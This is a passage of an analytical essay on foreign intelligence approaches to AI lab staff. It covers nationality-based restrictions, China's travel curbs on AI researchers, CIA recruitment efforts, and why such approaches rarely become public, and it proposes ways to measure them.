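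Anthropic's foreign staff faced something close to such a ban when a Commerce Department order of 12 June cut them off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but only for those two models.

The department was responding to reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, so spies do not seem to have been the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) also mentions the models' hacking abilities, along with a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Still, the episode showed foreign employees that they could lose access to their own work overnight because of their citizenship. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under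 fire* (Combs, 2026) reported mounting criticism of the restrictions.

Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* speculated about which senior people the order might affect. It named Jan Leike, a German who helps lead Anthropic's AI safety research. It also listed the company's chief financial officer because of his Indian origin, without stating his citizenship. The order concerned citizenship, and the article confused this with ancestry.

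### The case against judging people by nationality

Harris and Harris give the strongest argument for treating Chinese staff as a particular risk. They write that China's Ministry of State Security pressures people through relatives and property in China, beginning with small penalties such as restricting a relative's healthcare. A former national security executive told them that Chinese students at a Berkeley dormitory panicked during a power cut because they couldn't make a required check-in. The story passed through several people before reaching Harris and Harris, and it concerns students, not lab staff. If accurate, it describes people under threat, and a Chinese engineer in that position would warrant protection at least as much as suspicion.

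Their argument also makes a ban on foreign nationals look like a poor remedy. They say the ministry also targets American citizens of Chinese origin, whom the ban wouldn't cover. A rule based on ancestry would cover them, but it would punish Americans for where their families came from. A ban on foreigners also wouldn't have stopped Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen and Twitter manager convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia.

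Even if every spy at a lab had the same nationality, nearly everyone of that nationality there would be innocent. Suppose Anthropic employed 1,000 people from one country (an invented figure), including all of the two or three spies in the earlier calculation. At least 99.7% of the group would still be innocent.

Just Security adds a practical objection. According to a Georgetown University research centre it cites, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. If American labs can't hire such people, or can't let them use the best models, some will go elsewhere. China is recruiting, so a rule meant to keep knowledge from China could lead some of these researchers to take it there.

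The article recommends vetting employees according to what they can access. Most would need only basic checks, while the few who could move model weights would face close scrutiny of their finances and foreign contacts. Similarly, American arms-export rules already let a company screen certain foreign employees for continuing ties to particular countries instead of rejecting them for their nationality alone. One obstacle is a California law that can require employers to offer job candidates a copy of a background report, which is awkward if the report concerns suspected espionage. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

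Even under this approach, a lab might have to keep its Chinese staff away from some weapons-related tests, however trustworthy they are, because the same arms-export rules set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

Aschenbrenner's experience suggests that labs find the subject difficult to discuss. According to Futurism, he says OpenAI's human resources department called his warning about Chinese espionage "racist" and "unconstructive". OpenAI has disputed other parts of his account, and the department may have objected to how he worded the warning. A company can take spying seriously and still object to a warning that treats its Chinese employees as suspects. But if staff expect that reaction, some will keep quiet even when a colleague's behaviour is suspicious.

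## Chinese AI staff and warnings about American approaches

China restricts foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers, partly because officials fear the researchers will give away secrets. The Ministry of State Security says foreign spies are targeting Chinese AI, and the CIA openly invites Chinese people in "advanced technology fields" to contact it. The ministry's warnings, the CIA's statements and the press reports about travel don't document any attempt by American officers to recruit Chinese AI engineers, though the officers have an obvious reason to try.

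### From advice to permits

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers would disclose confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States would detain executives and use them as a bargaining chip. Officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai issued warnings, but there was no official ban, according to GZERO Media (2025). People who did travel had to report their contacts in detail when they came back, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

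In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* linked this to tighter government rules for the company. According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the government or from DeepSeek's managers, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered. If the managers acted alone, they may simply have wanted to stop rivals from poaching their staff.

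In May 2026 Bloomberg described a stricter system, under which some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). The authorities chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives at state companies, but applying such limits to private firms was unusual.

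Bloomberg's sources were also unnamed. Ghosh (2026) wrote in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had also begun to require approval for the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to travel, even on short trips. The industry ministry again did not respond, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026).

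China has published one related measure. State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology import and export regulations or are deemed to endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules do not officially confirm Bloomberg's reports of permits for AI staff. Bloomberg treats the two as separate, and the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) write in *841 号令深度解读* that the rules do not create a general requirement to get approval before leaving.

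The permit system is therefore known only from anonymous sources, but three news organisations have reported restrictions of this kind over 19 months. On the Admiralty scale, the claim that China limits travel by some AI staff could reasonably get a 2.

### Why keep researchers at home?

Travel limits can serve several purposes, and most of them don't require a foreign spy.

The reports most often mention protecting secrets. A researcher can give one away in a job interview or over dinner at a conference, without meeting an intelligence officer. An official could want to prevent this without believing that anyone was trying to recruit the researcher.

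The reports contain less evidence that officials feared recruitment. None of them mentions officials catching an American service approaching an AI researcher. The best hint is that travellers must report their contacts after a trip, since officials who worried only about arrests would not need to know whom travellers had met. But this information would also help officials find out about American investors and employers, and The Decoder lists American companies buying Chinese technology among Beijing's fears.

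In 2018, Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive at the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Fear of a similar arrest could explain why officials advised AI executives to avoid America and its allies. It is a poor explanation for taking someone's passport, since people who fear arrest abroad can choose to stay home.

A desire to keep talent in China explains the passport limits better. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said American companies were offering "sport star salaries", so it was hardly surprising that China wanted to stop people leaving. Extending the limits to families fits this motive, because researchers are less likely to emigrate if their children can't follow. But it also fits a security motive, because relatives can carry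 information or come under pressure abroad.

The sale of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore, shows that the Chinese government can fear losing technology through an ordinary acquisition. After Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, China demanded that the deal be undone. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China while they investigated. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel limits were not necessarily linked to this dispute.

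Like OpenAI's fingerprint scanners, the travel limits are weak evidence that a foreign service has contacted anyone.

### What the Ministry of State Security describes

On 17 May 2026 the ministry said foreign spy agencies had targeted strategic industries including rare earths, semiconductors and AI, according to *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry warned about recruitment, phishing and purchases on the dark web, but the article describes no AI case and doesn't identify a company, an employee or a stolen model.

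Other Chinese warnings are much more detailed. China's secrecy agency described one case in May, which Global Times retold in *China's state security authority detains official for spying for 20,000 yuan*. The ministry published two more, which appear in Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* and state broadcaster CCTV's *军工企业骨干遭围猎* (2026).

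| Target | Recruiter's cover | How it began | What the recruiter wanted later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government employee surnamed Lü | A research institution abroad; they met on a professional networking site | Paid articles | Unpublished content, then official documents | He turned himself in and was held criminally liable for espionage |
| A defence researcher surnamed Zhang | An investment consulting firm | Dinners, gifts and a paid advisory role on academic topics | Progress on classified projects | He reported the contact and was not prosecuted |
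| An arms-trade employee, also surnamed Zhang | A diplomat from "country A", then embassy staff from "country B" | A few hundred dollars for a translation; help with a visa | Contracts and material about weapons | He was arrested, and the case was still open in August 2026 |

These stories closely resemble what the Five Eyes bulletin describes and Burkett's account of the CIA's own method. Lü received more than 20,000 yuan (about $2,770) for 22 articles, and the requests became more sensitive over time. The consulting firm in the first Zhang's story is a cover company. Its supposed project manager flattered him while he was a postdoctoral researcher abroad, then introduced a colleague who could stay in touch after he went home. In October 2026 the ministry warned again that foreign services use friendship, shared interests and small favours to win over people with access to secrets, according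 to ifeng's *国安部披露* (2026).

The resemblance makes the stories plausible, since the method would suit any intelligence service. It doesn't confirm them, because the Chinese authorities could have written them to fit a familiar pattern.

None of the three targets worked in AI. A further warning, in June, was more relevant to the technology industry. Foreign services were paying people recruited online to take photographs and measurements at military and technology exhibitions, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). But these recruits worked part-time, and the examples concerned aircraft and military electronics.

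The three cases don't establish an American connection either. The ministry has accused the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, by name in the past, according to 聯合新聞網's *諜戰升溫 陸稱稀土、AI遭竊密*. Here it referred only to "country A", "country B" or "overseas".

### The CIA's open invitation

In 2025 the CIA released Mandarin recruitment videos that its director, John Ratcliffe, said were aimed at Chinese officials. On 12 February 2026 it released another, about a fictional army officer who contacts the agency because his leaders' corruption disgusts him, as CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* reported.

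The film is about a soldier, but in the Chinese text published with it, the CIA asks whether readers work in "intelligence, diplomacy, economics, science, or advanced technology fields", or deal with people who do, according to AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026). This description would fit an engineer at DeepSeek, although the passage does not mention AI.

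A CIA official told CBS News that the earlier videos had "reached millions of people and inspired new sources", but the agency declined to give figures. The official added that the CIA wouldn't release more videos if they didn't work, but government agencies may repeat methods that have failed. *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026) reports that CNN also heard that the videos had produced recruits inside China. The agency would benefit from making this claim even if it were false, because it could encourage volunteers and worry Chinese investigators. Neither report identifies the new sources' jobs.

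A public video also differs from an approach to a particular person because the viewer makes the first contact, much as Aldrich Ames did when he walked into the Soviet embassy. If a Chinese engineer replied and a CIA officer then asked for her company's training methods, the approach would begin with the officer's request.

There is better evidence that the CIA wants information from Chinese AI companies. On 8 September 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference in Washington that much of the intelligence needed to compete with China now lies in the private sector, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, relaying the New York Times, reports that he said Chinese companies in fields such as AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate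 targets. Earlier administrations generally tried to distinguish spying for defence and foreign policy from spying for economic reasons.

Global Times complained in *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) that the CIA was "explicitly putting companies in its sights", which fairly describes what Ellis said. A senior official speaking openly about his own agency is a stronger source than a rival government's warning. But the reports of Ellis's remarks don't mention recruiting AI engineers, and an agency can also spy on a company by hacking it or intercepting its calls.

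The Pentagon may want to use business cover itself. ChinaTechNews' *Pentagon looks to build a deep-cover spy program to confront China* (2026) reports that half a dozen unnamed people described a programme, still at the planning stage, in which American operatives would pose as businesspeople as part of an economic campaign against China and other competitors. This is evidence of what American officials would like to do, and can't explain any approach that has already happened.

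### Three partial answers

If the ministry's cases are accurate, they show that a recruiter contacted someone, that a foreign state was behind the contact, and that the aim was to obtain secrets. That covers three of the four questions, but the targets were not AI staff.

The CIA's video leaves no doubt about which state is involved or its aim, and its invitation covers people in technology, but it doesn't show contact with an identifiable employee. Although the travel restrictions concern AI staff, the reports about them don't describe any contact by a foreign service.

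Nobody has reported that the CIA recruited at DeepSeek, but a careless writer could combine these reports into a convincing story that it did. That claim would get a 6 for credibility.

### What outsiders can't check

Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors. Other countries also close parts of spy trials, but the public can often learn something from the open parts. Without the open hearings in Linwei Ding's case, most people would still think he stole Google's files for the Chinese government.

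The arms-trade case is an example of such a one-sided account. While the case was still in progress, CCTV reported that Zhang had confessed, quoted his remorse and told viewers he would certainly be punished severely. The report includes nothing from a defence lawyer. It doesn't give Zhang's full name or his employer's, so a foreign journalist would have trouble finding anyone to ask. The story may be true, but it was published as a safety lesson, and the ministry chose the details to suit that lesson.

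State control of the press also makes repeated coverage less useful as evidence. Global Times and CCTV both retell official posts, so a story in several Chinese outlets may come from a single source.

An AI employee who had turned down a foreign recruiter would have little reason to tell a reporter. A Chinese engineer who spoke out, as CNN's interviewees did about the fake consultancies, could be asked what he had told the recruiter and why he was talking to a foreign journalist. Bloomberg's sources insisted on anonymity even to discuss travel permits, a much safer subject.

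The ministry's silence about AI cases is therefore hard to interpret. The ministry may have none, or it may be keeping them secret to protect an investigation or a company's reputation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its new exit rules only once there were cases. But the government has a great deal of control over which cases they hear about.

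American secrecy keeps evidence from the US side out of public view. The United States lost a string of spies in China to a two-year counterintelligence campaign that began in 2010. If the CIA now has a source at a Chinese AI company, it has good reason to keep quiet, because that person could be imprisoned or killed if exposed.

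## Why the true number of approaches is unknown

Governments keep many approaches secret, and much of the evidence is lost before any government could hide it. The public learns about an approach only if the target notices it, somebody reports it, investigators attribute it to a state, and someone who knows about it discloses it. If any of these steps fails, the public record looks the same as if the approach had never happened. The lack of confirmed cases at the labs could therefore mean that hardly anyone is trying to recruit lab staff, or that many people are and the evidence is lost.

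### How an approach disappears

A skilled recruiter is hard to notice. In the early stages of the method Burkett describes, an officer asks for nothing secret. If the officer decides that an engineer has poor access or would never cooperate, he stops calling, and the engineer remembers him as a pleasant acquaintance. People are most likely to notice clumsy approaches, so the known cases are a poor guide to how skilled ones work.

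An engineer who becomes suspicious may still say nothing. She may be unsure or embarrassed, as the head of the Renew Democracy Initiative was about reporting a woman he had met at a conference. If she has already accepted money or answered a few questions about her work, she would be reporting herself as well as the recruiter. An engineer on a work visa could lose both her job and her right to stay in the country. Foreign staff at Anthropic may be especially wary after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

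A target who has agreed to help the recruiter has the strongest reason to keep quiet, so a lab's own files will tend to contain failed approaches rather than successful ones. These are all reasons to expect lab staff not to report approaches, but no published survey seems to have measured how often this happens.

Once a report reaches a lab's security team, the team has to work out who was behind the contact. It can read the messages and check whether the sender's claimed consultancy exists, but it can't make a foreign bank name the owner of an account. It also has little reason to spend weeks investigating, because blocking the sender protects the company equally well whether the sender was a spy, a fraudster or a rival. A security service might know who the sender was, if the lab tells it about the contact.

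A lab that learns a state was behind an approach to its staff may prefer not to announce it. Its customers trust it with confidential data, and a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in autumn 2026, won't want to raise doubts about its staff. A share offering can also lead to disclosure, because companies have to warn investors about risks, as Anthropic did about applicants with false identities. But one failed attempt to recruit an engineer would probably not matter enough to investors to require disclosure.

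Governments keep quiet about an approach to protect the informant or intercepted message that revealed it. They may also want to keep watching a recruiter, or to charge him with a lesser offence they can prove without showing secret evidence. Often there is nobody to charge, because the recruiter is abroad and an employee who refused him has committed no crime. Prosecutions are also slow. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo in 2022 for what he did at Twitter in 2014 and 2015. At that pace, a case about an approach made in 2026 would reach a jury in about 2033.

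### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that targets notice 30 percent of approaches and report 30 percent of the ones they notice. Investigators then attribute 20 percent of the reported approaches to a state, and 10 percent of the attributed ones become public. All four percentages are invented. The share of approaches that becomes public is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0018

That is 0.18 percent, or about one approach in 560.

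Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to reason about events that nobody has observed. Let m be the number of public cases that one would expect on average. If approaches become public independently of one another, the chance of seeing no public case at all is about e⁻ᵐ, which is 5 percent when m is 3. So when nobody has seen a case, 3 is the upper limit on the expected number, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Dividing it by the share of approaches that becomes public gives an upper limit on the approaches themselves:

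3 ÷ 0.0018 ≈ 1,670

If half of the approaches survive each step instead, 6.25 percent become public, and the limit falls to 3 ÷ 0.0625 = 48. The table shows both limits at each of the four steps.

| | Survival of 30%, 30%, 20% and 10% | Survival of 50% at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 1,670 | 48 |
| Noticed by the target | 500 | 24 |
| Reported | 150 | 12 |
| Attributed to a state | 30 | 6 |
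| Expected public cases | 3 | 3 |

Both columns use the same public evidence, but the higher limit is about 35 times the lower one. If the labs employed 10,000 people for three years, or 30,000 years of employment in total, the higher limit would mean one approach for every 18 years of employment and the lower limit one for every 625. Nobody outside the labs and the intelligence services can choose between these limits, because nobody else knows how approaches go missing from the public record.

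The figure of 1,670 is the highest number of approaches that the lack of public cases doesn't rule out. It would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate, because zero is just as compatible with the evidence. The limit also rises as the assumed survival rates fall. If only one approach in a million became public, the limit would be 3 million, even if no spy had ever spoken to an engineer.

The calculation also assumes that there are no public cases. If evidence emerged that a Saudi service had approached Abdulrahman Alfozan to obtain OpenAI's secrets, the count would be one. The upper limit on the expected number would rise from 3 to about 4.7, and the two limits on approaches would become roughly 2,640 and 76.

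The assumption that each approach is exposed independently is also doubtful. If one recruiter writes to 50 engineers, a single investigation may expose all 50 approaches or none of them. The absence of public cases is then weaker evidence than it seems, and the true upper limit on the number of approaches is higher.

Some approaches are also harder to detect than others. If a careful service's approaches had only a 10 percent chance of passing each step needed to become public, one in 10,000 would do so. The upper limit on such approaches would then be 30,000, or three for every employee in the example. No service is likely to make that many careful approaches, so the public record puts no useful limit on their number.

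People inside the labs are in a much better position to estimate the number. In the first column of the table, security teams have received about 150 reports by the time the public can expect to have heard of three cases. If the teams shared their records and found that they had received no reports at all, only the first two steps would matter, and on the same invented percentages the limit would be 3 ÷ 0.09, or about 33 approaches. The labs could therefore reduce the uncertainty a great deal without catching any spies.

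### Why most alarms would be false

People who worry about hidden approaches can make the opposite mistake of treating every odd message as one. Suppose lab staff receive 10,000 unsolicited messages, 10 of them from a state's intelligence service. The security team's test flags 90 percent of the state's messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

The test catches 9 of the 10 messages, which sounds impressive. But it also flags about 500 of the other 9,990. The share of alarms that are right is:

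9 ÷ (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%

Even if a message to an engineer failed the test, there would still be a more than 98 percent chance that it came from an ordinary headhunter, salesman or fraudster. Real message volumes may be much larger. David Cattler, director of the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), said in August 2025 that one big defence contractor dealt with 65,000 phishing attempts a month (Joyce 2025, *DCSA Director*).

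The share of alarms that are right depends on how many messages came from a state, which nobody knows. If 100 of the 10,000 did, about 15 percent of the alarms would be right. If only one did, the share would be about 0.2 percent. Counting the alarms wouldn't help to determine the number, because the test would produce about 500 alarms if none of the messages came from a state and about 509 if ten did. A small change in how many ordinary recruiters were writing to staff would hide that difference.

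More evidence about each message helps. If the team applied a second, equally accurate test to the flagged messages, 8 of the 10 state messages would remain along with about 25 others, so roughly one in four of the remaining messages would come from a state. This works only if the two tests are independent. A vague offer of consulting work and an untraceable company are both warning signs of an intelligence service, but they are also signs of common fraud, so a fraudulent message that shows one will often show the other.

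### Where people have to report

The US government has tried to solve the reporting problem for people who know its secrets. Foreign intelligence services pursue such people. On 27 June 2025 the FBI arrested two Chinese nationals, Liren Lai and Yuance Chen. The Justice Department (2025) accused them of working in the United States for China's Ministry of State Security and helping it look for recruits in the US Navy.

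Lai had recruited Chen by 2021 and passed him instructions until Chen began dealing directly with the ministry's officers. Chen obtained photographs of a naval base in Washington State and took photos and videos of recruits and sailors in a recruiting station in California. He also collected identifying information about a Navy employee and kept biographical notes on people the ministry might want to approach, according to The Hans India's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026). Prosecutors alleged in the original complaint that he had contacted the employee over social media and that the ministry had taught him how to engage future sailors without exposing himself.

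Both men pleaded guilty to acting as agents of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, and to conspiring to do so. The Standard's *US imprisons two Chinese nationals for spying* (2026) reported that a court sentenced each of them to 30 months in prison on 30 October 2026. Their pleas are much better evidence of an intelligence service looking for recruits than anything public about the labs. Of the four questions, only the one about lab staff can be answered with a clear no.

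In January 2022, while Lai and Chen were in China, they arranged for people in the United States to leave a backpack with about $10,000 in a locker at a recreation centre in Livermore, California. The money was for national security information that the ministry had already received. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it did not name the person who had supplied that information, presumably after an earlier approach or by volunteering.

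The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), a directive that took effect in June 2017, requires Americans who have access to classified information or hold other sensitive positions to report certain contacts. They must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreigner that involves exchanging personal information. Casual public contact with a foreigner is exempt.

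Holders of security clearances must also report any attempt to get classified information from them, whether by elicitation, blackmail or enticement. They must give details such as the date, the person's name, the method of contact and the kind of information sought. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance, which for many would mean losing their job. An engineer at a lab, by contrast, might fear that reporting a contact would put her job at risk.

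The federal rule in eCFR's *Reporting requirements* requires companies that do classified work to report any contact suggesting that a foreign service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee, and any effort to elicit information from one, whatever the nationality of the person asking. They must also promptly send a written report of possible espionage to the nearest FBI office. A company that makes a required report about an employee may be protected from a defamation claim, which would remove one reason to stay silent.

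These rules should lead people to report a larger share of the approaches they notice. They may also help people notice approaches, because agencies have to explain the reporting duties to new staff and repeat the training every year. But a cleared employee won't report a recruiter she mistakes for a friend, and someone who has agreed to spy won't report the approach either. The Navy case doesn't prove that the rules worked, since the Justice Department did not say whether the Navy employee reported Chen.

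At a lab, the reporting rules apply only to work that involves government secrets and to staff with clearances or sensitive positions. For everyone else, a duty to report approaches would have to come from the lab's own policies.

Public totals exist for suspicious contacts reported by the defence industry, but not for the labs. HSToday, a homeland security news site, put the number of suspicious contact reports at nearly 24,000 in the 2021 financial year. Cattler said in August 2025 that DCSA had received more than 32,000 the year before. This rise of about a third doesn't show that foreign services became a third more active, because DCSA has run an awareness campaign to persuade staff to file more reports. If such campaigns work, the total will rise even when the number of approaches stays the same.

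Most of the reports are not considered serious, but officials give different figures. Cattler said that DCSA considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 serious. About a week later Matthew Redding, who runs the agency's industrial security work, cited 30,000 contacts and "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity", according to Vergun (2025), in *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. By these figures, between one in 11 and one in six reports is considered serious or credible. The officials may have used different definitions or rounded differently.

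DCSA also knows how many companies it oversees, so its reports can be expressed as a rate. With more than 10,000 companies, there are about three suspicious contacts per company each year and at most one serious contact for every two companies. Nobody can apply this rate to the labs, because defence contractors have different secrets and employ different people, and because the reports also cover attempts to get into a company's facilities.

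### What other totals count

In the best-known British estimate, MI5 chief Ken McCallum said in October 2023 that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reports the figure but doesn't break it down by employer or profession. McCallum did mention AI, and he told people at the cutting edge of technology that "geopolitics is interested in you". Some of the 20,000 may well have worked on AI, perhaps at Google DeepMind in London.

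Calculating a rate for lab staff from MI5's figure would require knowing how many of the people contacted worked at labs, how many employees the labs had, and over what period the contacts took place. It would also help to know how many contacts MI5 missed. The figure covers only online contact, so it leaves out anyone an officer befriended at a conference.

The unit can also change as a figure spreads. HSToday reported McCallum's earlier figure of more than 10,000 "disguised approaches" as at least 10,000 British nationals. If a recruiter contacts the same person three times, that could count as three approaches but only one national. In November 2025 a new MI5 alert described Chinese nationals using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale", according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). That alert was for members of Parliament, and "at scale"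 is too vague to compare with either number.

Networking sites count the fake accounts they block or remove. Fraudsters and spammers create most fake accounts in bulk, and these have no connection to intelligence services. Someone can use one account to contact thousands of people or nobody. A recruiter can also use a real person's account, which the site may have no reason to remove. The totals help in judging how well a site polices itself, but they don't show who was behind the accounts or whether the people contacted worked at labs.

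Lists of prosecutions rest on firmer evidence, but which cases they include depends on the charge. The Washington Examiner's *Former US Navy sailor sentenced to 200 months in prison* (2026) reported that a court sentenced Jinchao Wei, a former Navy sailor, to 200 months in January 2026 for selling military information to Chinese intelligence. A list of espionage convictions would include Wei but omit Lai and Chen, because prosecutors charged them as unregistered foreign agents, even though both admitted working for a Chinese intelligence service.

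Such a list would also have included Linwei Ding from January to August 2026, for economic espionage, although his case contained no evidence of an intelligence approach. Adding every foreign-agent case would cover Lai and Chen, but also people whose work for a foreign government did not involve recruiting anyone.

A list of defendants would not show how many people were approached. Lai and Chen would be two entries, but the number of sailors they considered or contacted could be much larger. The recruiters behind the fake consultancies would appear only if prosecutors charged them. Counting investigations instead of convictions would avoid some of these gaps. Redding said that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, which is about 730 a year, but that figure covers the whole country, and agents open cases before they know whether anything happened.

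### Measurements that could help

A confidential survey could find approaches that lab staff noticed but never reported. An outside body would have to run it, because few people would tell their employer that they had sold a report to a stranger. The questions should be about specific events, because an engineer may not know whether she has met an intelligence officer, but she can say whether anyone outside the company offered her money for a report in the past year, or asked which training methods had failed.

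The survey would measure the rate of suspicious contact, which could be higher or lower than the rate of actual approaches. Staff would mistake some ordinary headhunters and market researchers for intelligence officers, which would raise the total. The survey would also miss approaches that nobody noticed, and those that staff didn't report because they had something to hide or didn't trust the promise of confidentiality. Foreign employees might be especially likely to skip the survey if they feared for their visas.

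Researchers can protect people who answer sensitive questions by adding chance to their answers. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether the coin prompted a particular "yes", but if 51 percent of answers are "yes", about 2 percent of staff must have had the experience. The added chance makes the estimate less precise. With 5,000 respondents, the margin of error would be nearly 3 percentage points, so the survey could detect a contact that had happened to one employee in ten but not to one in a hundred.

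Labs could also pool their reports of suspicious contacts. Gekker and colleagues report that more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the people who wrote up the ranking work for a security company, but their examples of proposals that match its business do not include this one.

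Pooling reports would help labs attribute approaches as well as count them, because an offer that looks like ordinary business to one lab looks suspicious if the same fake consultancy has written to three others. It could also show which methods recruiters prefer. DCSA found that 21 percent of the reports it received from the defence industry involved the exploitation of experts, for example through paid consultations.

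The totals could still mislead. A lab that trained its staff well would file more reports and so appear to be targeted more often. Three labs might each report the same recruiter, so that he appears in the totals three times. If the figures became public, a lab might favor a narrow definition of a suspicious contact on its lawyers' advice, or a broad one if it wanted government help.

Reports to regulators would reduce the fear of publicity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that labs tell regulators how many employees they have flagged as possible insider risks, whether they train staff to recognise coercion, and whether people who think someone is targeting them have a confidential channel for reporting it. These disclosures are related to the number of approaches but would not reveal it, because an employee flagged for odd behaviour may never have met a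 recruiter, and a lab can have a reporting channel that nobody uses. A regulator could fill the gap by asking how many people had used the channel and what they had reported.

Existing law is unlikely to reveal the true number of approaches. Under California's SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That duty is meant for dangerous events involving AI models, so it would almost certainly not cover an engineer refusing to answer a stranger's questions.

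If the labs and a security service each kept a list of the recruiters they knew of, they could compare the two to estimate how many were on neither. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the labs knew of 40 recruiters, the service knew of 30, and 10 were on both lists. The labs would then know of a third of the recruiters on the service's list. If they also knew of a third of all recruiters, the total would be 120, and half of them would be on neither list.

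The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a recruiter's chance of being on the other. If the labs passed their reports to the service, the lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would also be too low if careful recruiters stayed off both lists.

Labs could measure the first two steps more directly by staging approaches themselves, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails. A security team could send messages from a fake consultancy to 200 employees who had agreed in advance to be tested at some point, count how many reported the message, and ask the rest what they had thought of it. The results would replace the invented 30 percent figures with measured ones, at least for messages from consultancies. Few labs are likely to test a slow friendship this way, because it would take months and involve deceiving colleagues about something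 much more personal.
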